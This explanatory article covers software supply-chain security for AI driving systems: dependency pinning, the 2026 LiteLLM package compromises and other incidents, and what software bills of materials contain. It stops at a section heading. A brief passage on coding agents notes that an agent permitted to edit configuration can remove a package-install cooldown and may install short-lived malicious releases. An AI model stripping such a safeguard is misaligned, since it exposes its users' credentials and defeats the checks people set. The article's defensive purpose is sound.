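# Software supply-chain security for safety-critical AI systems: software bills of materials, dependency pinning and the rules behind them

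## What a software supply chain is and why safety depends on it

Software supply-chain security is the branch of computer security that deals with the code, models and data that a product's makers obtain from others. Nearly every program contains such material. A company that builds a driver-assistance system or an infusion pump writes part of the software and takes the rest from open-source projects, commercial suppliers and public collections of trained neural networks. Someone wrote, compiled and published each piece, often with other people's pieces inside it. SLSA's *Terminology*, the glossary of an open specification for protecting these steps, defines a supply chain as "the sequence of steps resulting in the creation of an artifact", where an artifact is any fixed file or bundle of files. A finished program's supply chain therefore consists of its own source code, the steps that turned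 that code into a program, and the supply chains of everything it depends on.

A bad component in an online shop can leak customers' card numbers, but one in a car that steers and brakes itself can cause a crash. Driving software is therefore a good main example, and a practical one because three substantial driving systems publish their source code.

### The basic terms

Even a small program can depend on dozens of packages that its developer did not ask for. In its *Technical Advisory for Secure Use of Package Managers*, ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes a developer who writes about ten lines of JavaScript to run a web server and installs one package, a popular web framework named express. The package manager, a tool that fetches and installs published code, downloads express, the packages it needs, and the packages those need in turn, for a total of 68.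 Express itself names about 27 of them, and the remaining 40 or so come from further down the chain.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Any identifiable piece of software, model or dataset inside a larger system | The neural network that finds vehicles in a car's lidar data |
| Direct dependency | A component that a project itself names as necessary to build or run | The toy web server names express |
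| Transitive dependency | A component that arrives because another dependency needs it | Express needs router, and router needs path-to-regexp |
| Package registry | A service that hosts published packages and finds the file for a given name | npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python |
| Version range | A rule that accepts any of several versions | `numpy>=1.26,<3` accepts every release of this Python library from 1.26 up to, but not including, 3 |
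| Build | The process that turns source code and dependencies into files a computer can run | The command `colcon build` compiles the Autoware driving software |
| Hash | A short value computed from a file that changes if the file changes | The SHA-256 function gives 64 characters; alter one byte of the file and the 64 characters come out different |
| Vulnerability | An accidental flaw that an attacker could exploit | The JavaScript package node-serialize unpacks untrusted data unsafely |
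| Malicious release | A version of a genuine component into which an attacker has put harmful code | In April 2025 the official npm package for the XRP cryptocurrency contained a backdoor for stealing funds |

A software component can be a library, firmware, an AI system or a cloud service, according to *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance on software inventories from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners. The guidance separates first-party components, which come from the organisation that writes the inventory, from third-party components, which come from outside. For a car company, its own route planner is a first-party component and the Linux kernel is a third-party one.

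Much of the trouble in software supply-chain security comes from confusing a package's name with its file. The name can point to a new file tomorrow, but the file itself never changes, because altering even one byte makes it a different file. SLSA describes a registry as a service that resolves a changeable name into an unchangeable file, and publishing as updating that link. A developer who accepts a version range therefore leaves part of the choice of file to whoever publishes next, and that choice is made when the installation runs. Recording the file's hash instead fixes the exact file in advance.

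Vulnerabilities and malicious releases both put dangerous code in the product. The remedy for a vulnerability is normally a newer version, but when a release is malicious, the newest version may be the one to avoid. Both problems are larger when the package is popular. ENISA counts nearly 100,000 packages that depend directly on express.

### The anatomy of a driving stack

A driving stack is the software that perceives, plans and controls in an automated or assisted vehicle. Companies such as Waymo and Tesla keep theirs closed. The three open stacks that researchers study most are Autoware, which grew out of academic robotics; Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu; and openpilot, from the American company comma.ai. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025) places Autoware and Apollo at Levels 3 to 4 of the industry's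 automation scale, where the system does the driving under set conditions. Openpilot is a Level 2 system, which keeps the lane and the distance to the car ahead while a human supervises.

Autoware is the easiest to examine because its developers document every layer. The bottom layer is the operating system, Ubuntu Linux. The next is middleware, which carries messages between the dozens of programs in the stack. Autoware uses ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System, while Apollo uses its own Cyber RT and openpilot uses a lightweight in-house messaging framework.

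The inference runtime comes next, and it executes trained neural networks on the vehicle's hardware. Autoware's *Source installation* pairs each supported Ubuntu release with particular versions of two Nvidia products: CUDA, for general computing on graphics chips, and TensorRT, for running networks fast. The networks themselves are separate files, which Autoware has downloaded from Hugging Face, a public host for AI models, since release 2.0.0. Autoware's *Installation* lists lidar-based object detection, camera-based object detection and traffic-light recognition as functions that need neural networks and a graphics chip, so a user who does without the networks loses all three. The slimmed-down edition, Autoware Core, has no neural networks for detecting objects.

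The last layer, the map, is easy to forget because nobody executes it. Autoware uses a cloud of surveyed points to work out where the car is, and a vector map on which somebody has drawn the crosswalks, stop lines, traffic lights and speed bumps. A stop line missing from the map is as much a component fault as a bug in the planner. In Autoware's *Docker installation*, the user starts a ready-made container, a bundle of programs with everything they need to run. The user attaches the map and the models to it as separate storage, so an inventory of the container alone will miss both.

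The supply chain also includes Autoware's own source code, a long list of ROS packages, and the Autoware Index, a registry of community extensions. Apollo is even larger, and Haque and colleagues counted over 1,500 libraries in it.

### What ships and what stays behind

Some of what shapes a driving system is outside the car. Haque and colleagues divide an autonomous vehicle's supply chain into open-source libraries, commercial modules such as mapping services, the manufacturer's own code, build and test pipelines, the update channel, and the online services that support vehicles on the road. The build and test pipelines belong to the development toolchain, which is the software used to train, build and test the product but not shipped in it.

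Comma.ai's *openpilot 0.11* gives an example. The company's engineers first train a "world model", a neural network with two billion parameters, on 2.5 million minutes of driving video, so that it can generate what the cameras would see next. They then train a second, small network, the driving policy, by letting it drive inside the generated video. Users receive the policy. The world model is part of the toolchain, though it is by far the larger of the two and the policy learned to drive from it.

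Test software is also part of the supply chain that safety depends on. Until this release, comma.ai checked its safety code with mull, a tool that alters a program to see whether the tests catch the change. Mull never ran in a car, but a broken copy could have let a weak test suite pass, and faults the tests missed could then have reached the car.

Attackers can also get in through the toolchain. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) points out that a compromised Python package could silently modify training data. This would affect the finished model, but the package would not be in the vehicle, so even a complete inventory of the shipped software would not reveal it. Some components, such as TensorRT, run both on developers' desktop test machines and in the vehicle.

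### Security and functional safety

Security means resisting attackers, while functional safety means freedom from unreasonable risk when electronics or software malfunction, with or without an attacker. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, predates most concern about malicious packages. Both fields deal with the same components but focus on different causes of failure, and a single flaw can matter to both.

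Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) reported an example from Autoware in *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They ran a code scanner over Autoware, Apollo and the simulator AirSim, and one warning concerned Autoware code that trims a rectangle to fit inside an image. The code adds the rectangle's left edge to its width and shortens the rectangle if the sum exceeds the image's width. The error arises because the numbers are unsigned 32-bit integers, which start again from 0 after 4,294,967,295.

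Suppose a detector from a different supplier finds a traffic light at the edge of the image and reports a rectangle that starts 5 pixels to the left of it, at −5. An unsigned integer cannot be negative, so the trimming code receives 4,294,967,291. When it adds the rectangle's width, say 200, the sum wraps round to 195. That is within the image's width of 1,920 pixels, so the code leaves the rectangle untrimmed. The next program then tries to cut out a picture that starts four billion pixels to the right of the image, and it may crash or read unrelated memory. The program that recognises red and green gets no usable picture of the light. If the planner treats a light of unknown colour as permission to continue, it plans no stop, and the controller sends no braking command.

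Autoware's developers fixed the real flaw within a month of the report. The sequence leading from that flaw to the missed red light is an illustration, which Cheng and colleagues did not demonstrate. Still, it shows a risk that is not visible from severity labels. The scanner rated this flaw a warning, below its top grade, and each of the two components could have passed its own tests, because the fault arises from their interaction.

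The steps are the same when an attacker causes the failure, but the odds are different. A safety engineer can argue that a rectangle at −5 is rare and that a rare miss is tolerable. But an attacker who has slipped code into the detector can make it send −5 at every junction, or at just one.

Engineers can limit the damage with a barrier that does not depend on the components behind it. In *Safety*, comma.ai sets two requirements for openpilot: the driver must always be able to take back control at once, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. Separate code on the panda, a small board between openpilot and the car, enforces the driver's ability to take over, as comma.ai explains in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*. The steering limit restricts what a faulty or hostile driving model can do, but at maximum steering the car still moves one metre sideways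 in 0.9 seconds. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so the driver has less than a second before it crosses the line.

Limits on steering and braking commands cannot make up for a command that the model fails to issue. If the model does not see a stationary truck, for example, openpilot relies on the driver to brake.

### Four questions about every component

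An engineer who wants to trust a component in a vehicle has four things to find out:

1. What is in the system?
2. Is it the version that somebody reviewed?
3. Where did it come from?
4. Is it fit for this use?

Different practices serve each one. Software bills of materials list the contents. Pinning, which fixes a dependency to one exact version or file, keeps the contents the same as when they were reviewed. Signatures and provenance records tie a file to its source and its builder. Qualification gathers evidence that a component suits a stated safety use. People often assume that success at one means success at another, but real components show that it does not.

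A team can check out release 2.0.0 of Autoware and know exactly which driving code it has. But the steps in Autoware's installation guide also include upgrading the installed ROS packages to their latest versions. A second team that follows the same steps some months later may end up with packages that have the same names but different code.

An exact record of versions is also not enough if the review covered a different machine. On Ubuntu 22.04, Autoware installs TensorRT 10.8 on ordinary desktop processors and 10.3 on the Jetson Orin, an Nvidia computer small enough to put in a vehicle. A team that tests on desktops and drives with the Jetson can record both versions correctly, but its test results still come from a different version of the runtime than the one in the car.

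The poisoned XRP package passes the version check even though it contains a backdoor. A developer who had pinned that release by its hash would have received the same file on every machine, from the official registry and under the genuine name. To catch the backdoor, someone would have had to read the code or check whether the file came from the project's public source.

By contrast, no attacker tampered with node-serialize, but its latest version is 11 years old and has a critical flaw. Its maintainers have abandoned it, and ENISA notes that the recommended remedy is not to use it.

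A component with no flaws can still be unfit for a particular use. A lidar detection model may be genuine, unaltered and perform well on the vehicle it was trained for. If the sensor is mounted half a metre lower on a delivery robot, no signature or hash will show whether the model can still detect a child behind a parked car. Engineers can test the model on the robot, but their results apply only to the file they tested, and without a hash they cannot tell whether the robot is still running that file.

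## How a compromised component reaches an AI system

LiteLLM is a free Python package that gives programs a single interface to more than a hundred language models. Developers and build servers install it 15 to 20 million times a week, often as a dependency of other AI tools. Attackers put malicious code into its official releases in March 2026 and again in October. The maintainers and the Python registry, PyPI, published detailed accounts of the attacks, with almost minute-by-minute timelines. LiteLLM is not used to steer cars, but engineers train and test driving models with Python tools from the same registry, and a malicious release of one of those tools would spread the same way.

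### March 2026: a stolen publishing token

The attack began with a different program, Trivy, a security scanner that developers run to look for known vulnerabilities in their own software. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used a hijacked service account to publish a poisoned version, 0.69.4, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). The group also tampered with trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy inside GitHub's automated build service. Projects usually select a version of such an add-on by its tag, a label that anyone in control of the add-on can move to different code. TeamPCP moved 75 of the 76 tags, so even projects that asked for an old, trusted version by one of those tags received the attackers' code.

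LiteLLM's maintainers ran the scanner Trivy in their build pipeline, the automatic steps that test and publish each new version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) blame three features of that pipeline. It fetched Trivy without pinning a version. All its steps shared one environment, so Trivy could read whatever the publishing step could read. The tokens for publishing to PyPI and two container registries were also stored permanently in that environment. Trivy did not need these tokens but could read them all, and the attackers obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials.

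The attackers used the token to bypass the pipeline and upload version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, followed soon afterwards by version 1.82.8. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack, but checking where the files came from would have shown that they had no matching build. Both versions collected passwords, access keys and cloud credentials and sent them to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.7 hid its malicious code in LiteLLM's gateway, the part that companies run as a server. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python runs every time it starts, which put a machine at risk even if nobody there ever used LiteLLM.

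A bug in the malicious code exposed the attack by making the code launch copies of itself until the memory ran out. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a developer named McMahon found his computer frozen shortly after Python started. He traced the problem to the newly installed LiteLLM package and published his findings, and the news spread within the hour. Trend Micro, a security company, describes engineers watching production servers crash on the same day for the same reason. Malware that only copied credentials and exited would have been much harder to notice.

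Sources disagree on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts it at 2 hours and 32 minutes. It says the first user report came after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and staff took roughly as long again to quarantine the package, which stops anyone from installing it. Thirteen users filed reports.

The download figures favour PyPI's account, in which the malicious releases were available for 152 minutes rather than 40. Those releases received more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM usually gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or some 68,000 in 40 minutes, which is too few to account for the total even if every install had fetched a malicious version. Over 152 minutes the same rate gives about 258,000 installs, of which 119,000 is 46%. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installs take whatever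 version is newest. The number of victims is harder to know, because one build server can download the same package dozens of times a day and some machines will have fetched both malicious versions.

Most users who escaped did not have to do anything that day. Anyone who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier was safe, and a lock file would have kept them there. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were also safe, because the maintainers had pinned its dependencies and did not build it from the PyPI package. The people most likely to be caught unawares had never chosen LiteLLM and received it as an unpinned transitive dependency.

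The attackers used the Trivy compromise to publish malicious versions of telnyx, a communications company's Python package, as well as LiteLLM. The telnyx versions stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Most malware on PyPI arrives in a new package, often with a name that imitates a popular one, and the attacker has to hope that somebody installs it. PyPI points out that these attacks instead put the code into packages that already had many users. Stolen credentials can then give the attackers access to more packages, and the cycle continues as long as the thefts succeed.

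### October 2026: a genuine pipeline and a false source

After March, the maintainers replaced their credentials, split the pipeline into isolated environments, and began pinning the pipeline's tools and signing LiteLLM's container images. They also planned to replace the permanent PyPI token with Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI issues a short-lived credential for each release. Seven months later, the attackers took control of the pipeline itself, so they did not have to steal a publishing token.

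*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to an old leak. On 27 May, an employee's commit to a public code repository included a configuration file containing the master key to the company's LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system that let AI agents propose changes to the company's code. Staff quickly spotted the error, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key. Anyone who had copied it could still use it, and somebody used it on 10 October.

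The platform held a GitHub token so that the agents could file their proposals. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's powers. The attacker extracted it and then ran workflows on throwaway branches of internal repositories to collect two engineers' tokens. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that those workflows ran at 22:11 and 22:12 UTC and that the attacker deleted the records minutes later. Nothing visible happened to the releases for the next eleven days.

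On 21 October the attacker tried to point the release pipeline at a copy of the code under a lookalike account name, Berri-AI instead of BerriAI. The repository's strict approval rules blocked the change, but the attacker then used the owner's token to switch the rules off. Publishing still required one person to start a release and another to approve it. The approver is normally a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office, but that week the maintainers had relaxed this requirement to ship fixes faster. As a result, any two engineers could publish a release, and the attacker had the tokens of two.

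LiteLLM version 1.107.0 went up on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, and container images followed a few minutes later. LiteLLM said its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious release, so a user who checked only the signature would have accepted it. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads.

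| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Way in | Poisoned scanner in the pipeline | Leaked key that nobody cancelled |
| Builder of the release | The attackers, outside the pipeline | LiteLLM's pipeline, from the attackers' source |
| First outside report | After 1 hour 19 minutes | After about 27 minutes |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 44 minutes |
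| Downloads | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official container image | Clean | Malicious |

The last row matters most for drawing lessons from March, because users of the official image were safe then, but in October the same image carried the malware. The labels "latest" and "main-stable", which many installations follow automatically, pointed to the compromised version until 14:20 UTC. The private enterprise edition was not affected.

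Detection went better, though not because of anything LiteLLM did. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06 UTC. The maintainers became aware of it shortly before 13:00 UTC (6:00 a.m. Pacific time). They took longer to remove the container images than the PyPI package because they first had to wake the colleagues who had access.

Downloads ran at about 470 a minute in October, compared with about 780 in March. More projects may have pinned their versions after the first attack. But PyPI and Wiz may count downloads differently, and a fall in LiteLLM's popularity would also lower the rate, so the comparison is weak evidence that pinning became more common.

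The repairs made after March were useful, but they addressed a different weakness. Short-lived credentials stop a thief from publishing with an old token, and isolated environments keep a scanner away from release secrets, but neither stops someone who can rewrite the pipeline's instructions. Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token would also have let the attacker remove the office-device requirement. The approval rules had some value because they forced the attacker to make an obvious override at least about half an hour before publication, but nobody was watching for it.

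### Two earlier routes

In December 2022, an attacker compromised the nightly build of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks, without using stolen credentials. The nightly build, which contains the newest code, needed a package called torchtriton that PyTorch kept on its own server. The attacker registered the same name on PyPI, where nobody had claimed it. When users installed the nightly build on Linux with pip, Python's standard installer, pip installed the public package instead of PyTorch's own. Security researchers call this dependency confusion. The attacker's package copied files, including access keys, from the machines of people who installed the build between 25 and 30 December. Users of PyTorch's stable releases, a much larger group, were unaffected because those releases did not use the package.

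In December 2024, attackers hijacked the build process of Ultralytics, a computer-vision library known for its object-detection models, and added code that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, traces the attack to the project's automated GitHub workflows and then to its PyPI token. The first compromised versions were 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. The maintainers then published clean releases and believed the matter closed, but the attackers used the token to publish two more compromised versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46.

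PyPI has since closed another route, which no one is known to have used. It used to let a project add new files to a release of any age, so an attacker with a stolen token could have added malware to a version that users had trusted for years. Larson reports that the registry now rejects new files once a release is 14 days old.

### What the attackers reached

In all these cases the harmful code ran on the computers where people develop, build and host software. Trivy's ran mainly on build servers. The PyTorch package reached the machines of people trying out unfinished versions, and the Ultralytics code reached anyone who installed or upgraded the library while the compromised releases were available. LiteLLM spread widest, because developers have it on their laptops, build servers fetch it, and companies run it as a live gateway that holds the keys to their AI accounts. These gateways are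 shipped products, and some of them were among the servers that crashed in March.

Martin writes that within about four and a half hours of the October upload, somebody was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz recognised the pattern as "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services at the account holder's expense. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach through the October release, but a company can lose credentials without noticing and has little reason to announce the loss. Australian police have charged two men in connection with the March campaign, alleging that they are members of TeamPCP.

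All of this malware went after credentials, files and computing time rather than trying to change what a product does. Stolen credentials can still put a maker of driving software at risk. Suppose its build server runs a compromised scanner and can also upload the trained driving policy to the server that sends updates to its cars. Although the scanner never runs in a car, the attacker can now publish updates under the company's name. TeamPCP had the same kind of access to another publisher five days before the LiteLLM release. If the company signs updates on a separate machine that the build server cannot control, the stolen credentials are not enough to get a malicious update onto cars. LiteLLM's October pipeline did not provide this separation once the attacker had the owner's token.

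Developers can also avoid the risk of a compromised package by not installing it. In May 2026, in a campaign that researchers named Mini Shai-Hulud, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the official Python package of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM sends requests to Mistral's models but was unaffected, because its developers had written their own code for those requests and never installed Mistral's package.

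### When coding agents do the installing

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes code and runs commands on a computer, including commands that install packages. The two LiteLLM attacks are direct evidence about two parts of the risk, the packages that AI tools bring in and the credentials that agents hold.

LiteLLM lists agent frameworks and MCP servers among the ways people received the March release without choosing to install it. An MCP server is a small program that gives an AI model access to an outside tool or data. McMahon, who uncovered the attack, received the package through a plugin for Cursor, an AI code editor. A policy requiring him to review each package he chose would not have covered LiteLLM.

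The evidence from October shows the risk of giving agents overly broad credentials. An agent that proposes code changes needs permission to do that and little else. LiteLLM's platform gave its agents a token that controlled every repository the company owned, so a leaked key for an experimental tool was enough to take control of the release pipeline, without any error by the agents.

An agent that installs packages by itself can be more exposed to short-lived attacks because it may install them more often. Both LiteLLM attacks lasted less than three hours on PyPI, so the risk depended on how often a machine installed the newest version. A developer who did so once a week, at a random moment, would have had about a 1% chance of installing the October release, which was on PyPI for 104 of the week's 10,080 minutes. An agent that set up a fresh environment every hour would certainly have installed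 it, and would have run the malware with whatever credentials the environment contained while the maintainers were asleep.

The arithmetic assumes that the agent takes the newest version, which pip does by default. PyPI recommends a cooldown, a rule that refuses releases less than, say, three days old. A developer can set it once for a whole machine, and it then applies to every pip or uv command run there, including the agent's. A three-day cooldown would have been more than long enough to avoid either LiteLLM release. But the setting does not carry over to a new container, and an agent with permission to edit the configuration file can remove it.

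## What a software bill of materials contains

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of a program's components and how they depend on one another. CISA calls it a "nested inventory" because components can contain other components.

Consider lightwatch, an invented program that finds traffic lights in camera images and reports their colour. Its maker, a fictional supplier called Northlane, sells it to carmakers as one module of a driving stack. Northlane's engineers wrote the main program and took four components from elsewhere:

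- framekit, an open-source library for cropping and resizing images
- pixjpeg, an open-source decoder for JPEG pictures, whose source code framekit's developers copied into their own project
- runnet, a commercial inference runtime from a company called Corvid, which the carmaker installs on the vehicle's computer
- signalnet, a trained neural network that tells red from green, which Northlane bought from another company

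The engineers also use a testing library, checkit, which does not ship with the product.

### How an SBOM differs from similar files

Developers keep several kinds of list that an outsider could mistake for an SBOM. One is the manifest, a file that names what their project needs. Lightwatch's manifest lists framekit 4.7 or later, any release of runnet 6, and checkit. It omits pixjpeg because nobody at Northlane asked for it, and signalnet because a build script downloads it separately.

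A lock file is closer to an SBOM because it records the exact versions the package manager chose, usually with their hashes. It would list framekit 4.8.0 instead of a range. But it is an instruction to one package manager and covers only what that tool installs, so it would miss both the copied decoder and the neural network.

A licence list gives the terms on which Northlane may use each component. Lawyers need it, but it is little help in finding a flawed release unless it also records versions and dependencies.

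A vulnerability report lists the flaws that researchers had published by the day of the scan, so it can be out of date the next day. An accurate SBOM for lightwatch 2.1.0 stays accurate for as long as that version is in use, so a scanner can produce a new vulnerability report from it every day.

### The seventeen fields

In July 2021, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published *The Minimum Elements*, a baseline for SBOMs with seven data fields: supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationship, SBOM author and timestamp. CISA and 17 partner agencies replaced it on 29 July 2026 with a list of 17 fields. The new list creates no legal duty, as TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out, but some laws and purchasing rules do require an SBOM.

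Nine of the fields describe the SBOM itself. Northlane's entries might look like this:

| Field | In the 2021 list? | Entry for lightwatch |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM author | Yes | Northlane |
| Author signature | No | A digital signature made with Northlane's key |
| Data format name | No | CycloneDX |
| Data format version | No | 1.7 |
| Generation context | No | Build |
| Timestamp | Yes | 16 November 2026, 09:30 UTC |
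| Tool name | No | The program that wrote the SBOM |
| Tool version | No | 3.2.0 |
| SBOM version | No | 1.0.0 |

The author is whoever operates the tool, who may not be the company that made the software. If a carmaker ran its own scan of lightwatch, the carmaker would be the author and Northlane would still be the producer.

The SBOM has its own version number so that Northlane can correct the inventory without changing the program. If an engineer finds a wrong licence entry, for example, Northlane can issue SBOM 1.0.1 for the same lightwatch 2.1.0. The SBOM also records the name and version of the tool that generated it, so if a release of that tool turns out to skip certain files, recipients can look up which of their SBOMs came from that release.

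The signature lets a recipient check that Northlane signed the SBOM and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the list is complete, and CISA's minimum elements don't include tests of completeness. Recipients can look for missing components using public source repositories or tools that analyse finished programs.

The other eight fields describe each component. Northlane's tool records the five entries below during the build, including one for lightwatch itself. The hash algorithm is a separate field, shown here in the column heading.

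| Name | Version | Producer | Identifier | Licence | SHA-256 hash (start) | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lightwatch | 2.1.0 | Northlane | `pkg:generic/lightwatch@2.1.0` | Proprietary | 8c1e… | framekit, runnet, signalnet |
| framekit | 4.8.0 | Framekit project | `pkg:generic/framekit@4.8.0` | Apache-2.0 | 41b7… | pixjpeg |
| pixjpeg | 2.0.3 | Pixjpeg project | `pkg:generic/pixjpeg@2.0.3` | BSD-3-Clause | d90f… | Nothing |
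| runnet | 6.2 | Corvid | `pkg:generic/runnet@6.2` | Proprietary | 7a35… | Unknown |
| signalnet | 7 | Withheld | `pkg:generic/signalnet@7` | Proprietary | e2c8… | Nothing |

The identifiers in the table are package URLs, which give the type of package, its name and its version. The poisoned LiteLLM release of March 2026, for example, has the package URL `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.7`. Software can match these reliably, whereas people spell a component's ordinary name in several ways. Another common scheme is CPE, which the US National Vulnerability Database uses. An entry needs at least one identifier, and an author who has several should give them all.

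The "producer" field replaces the 2021 field "supplier", which confused people when one organisation wrote a component and another distributed it. If Northlane downloads framekit through a Linux distribution, the producer is still the framekit project.

The hash is the most useful addition for detecting attacks. When TeamPCP moved the tags on Trivy's add-on, an inventory of names and versions would have stayed the same, but the hashes would have changed.

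A hash can be hard to check from outside, though. Northlane's build statically links framekit and pixjpeg, which means it copies their compiled code into the lightwatch program. The carmaker can compare the hash of the lightwatch file with the SBOM, but it has no separate framekit or pixjpeg file to check. It can check runnet, which is dynamically linked, meaning it stays in its own file that lightwatch loads when it starts.

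### Coverage, unknowns and corrections

The fields are of little use if the author fills them in for only half the components. According to CISA, the 2021 rules required only top-level dependencies in an SBOM, so Northlane could have listed framekit, runnet and signalnet and left out pixjpeg. The 2026 guidance calls for every component, including transitive dependencies at any depth. An author should also record copied code as if it were a separate component on which the copying project depends, so pixjpeg gets its own row. If runnet contained another copy of pixjpeg with different details, that copy would need a row as well.

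The coverage rule exists because recipients draw conclusions from what an SBOM omits. CISA wants a carmaker to be able to check the SBOM for a component with a newly discovered flaw and, if the component isn't listed, conclude that the flaw does not affect it. That conclusion is safe only if the list is complete or its gaps are marked. The SBOM's author must therefore say when information is missing and whether it is unknown or withheld.

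Lightwatch's SBOM has both kinds of gap. Corvid has not told Northlane what is inside runnet, so runnet's dependencies are listed as "unknown". Northlane knows who trained signalnet but considers the name a trade secret, so it writes "withheld". CISA asks SBOM authors to give recipients a way to enquire about withheld security information, and allows recipients to treat an SBOM as incomplete if essential data is missing.

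Suppliers in the car industry often buy from other suppliers and do not want the carmaker to know which ones. Catena-X's *CX-0158 Car SBOM v.1.0.0*, a standard from the industry's data-sharing network, has a "1-up-1-down principle", under which a company exchanges data only with its direct suppliers and direct customers. Anonymous entries represent the parts of the chain that a company keeps confidential. If an anonymous entry hides only the supplier's name, the carmaker can still search for the component. If it also hides the component's identity, the carmaker has to rely on the supplier to match the component to a security advisory.

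An SBOM may leave out files that are not code. A file of neural-network weights is a borderline case, and an SBOM that left out signalnet would not list the component that decides whether a light is red. The G7 countries published separate guidance on SBOMs for AI in May 2026.

The remaining practices concern upkeep and delivery. Each release needs its own SBOM, so a carmaker whose cars run three different releases of lightwatch needs three. Authors should correct errors promptly and get SBOMs quickly to the people entitled to them. The 2021 list called for recipients to tolerate mistakes because SBOM tools were immature. CISA now considers the tools good enough for recipients to expect accurate data. That judgement is generous, because tools still often miss components.

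### SPDX and CycloneDX

An SBOM also has to be in a format that other companies' software can read. The two widely used formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The 2021 baseline also named a third, SWID tags, but CISA and its partners dropped it because few tools support it. They advise organisations to accept any widely used format, as long as SBOMs for new software don't use an outdated version of it.

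SPDX is at version 3.0.1. The international standard in force, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, describes an older version, and ISO has submitted a draft based on version 3.0 to its members. A release candidate for version 3.1 appeared in January 2026. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), it adds sections for safety, services, hardware, supply chains and operations, and raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76.

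CycloneDX 1.7 is also a formal standard, published in full as Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). The CycloneDX project announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and promised that existing SBOMs will still work. The new version is to include the evidence behind a supplier's claim that a flaw does not affect its product.

Lightwatch's dependencies are the same in either format:

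```
lightwatch 2.1.0
├── framekit 4.8.0      static link
│   └── pixjpeg 2.0.3   static link
├── runnet 6.2          dynamic link
│   └── (unknown)
└── signalnet 7         data file
```

CycloneDX gives every component a label, called a `bom-ref`, that is unique within the file. CycloneDX's *Software dependencies* recommends the package URL for this purpose. A separate list then states which labels each component depends on. With the labels shortened, lightwatch's list reads:

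```
"dependencies": [
  { "ref": "lightwatch", "dependsOn": ["framekit", "runnet", "signalnet"] },
  { "ref": "framekit",   "dependsOn": ["pixjpeg"] },
  { "ref": "pixjpeg",    "dependsOn": [] },
  { "ref": "signalnet",  "dependsOn": [] }
]
```

The empty brackets after pixjpeg mean that it has no dependencies. Runnet has no line of its own, so the file doesn't show whether it has any. Because a missing line could also be an oversight, the author can use another part of the format, `compositions`, to declare that runnet's dependencies are unknown.

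SPDX treats each relationship as a small record with a "from", a "to" and a type. According to SPDX's *RelationshipType*, the type should complete a sentence between the two, such as "framekit `hasStaticLink` pixjpeg". Lightwatch would have these records:

| From | Relationship type | To |
|---|---|---|
| lightwatch | `hasStaticLink` | framekit |
| framekit | `hasStaticLink` | pixjpeg |
| lightwatch | `hasDynamicLink` | runnet |
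| lightwatch | `hasProvidedDependency` | runnet |
| lightwatch | `hasDataFile` | signalnet |
| lightwatch | `dependsOn` | signalnet |

Runnet has two records because lightwatch loads it dynamically and also relies on somebody else to install it. Signalnet needs two because SPDX specifies that `hasDataFile`, the type it offers for AI model files, does not imply a dependency. If Northlane left out the `dependsOn` record, a tool that follows only dependency links would skip the neural network.

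SPDX can therefore show how one component uses another, while the dependency list in CycloneDX shows only that it does. This difference matters when someone has to fix a flaw. If the flaw is in runnet, the carmaker may be able to replace one file on the vehicle's computer. If it is in framekit, Northlane has to rebuild lightwatch, because framekit's code is inside the program.

Neither format was designed for a single industry, and two suppliers can fill in the same format very differently. In October 2026, the Linux Foundation released the OpenChain Automotive SBOM Framework 1.0, a common framework for carmakers and their suppliers. It sets out required and recommended fields, criteria for completeness, and ways to exchange SBOMs along the supply chain.

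### Three SBOMs of the same program

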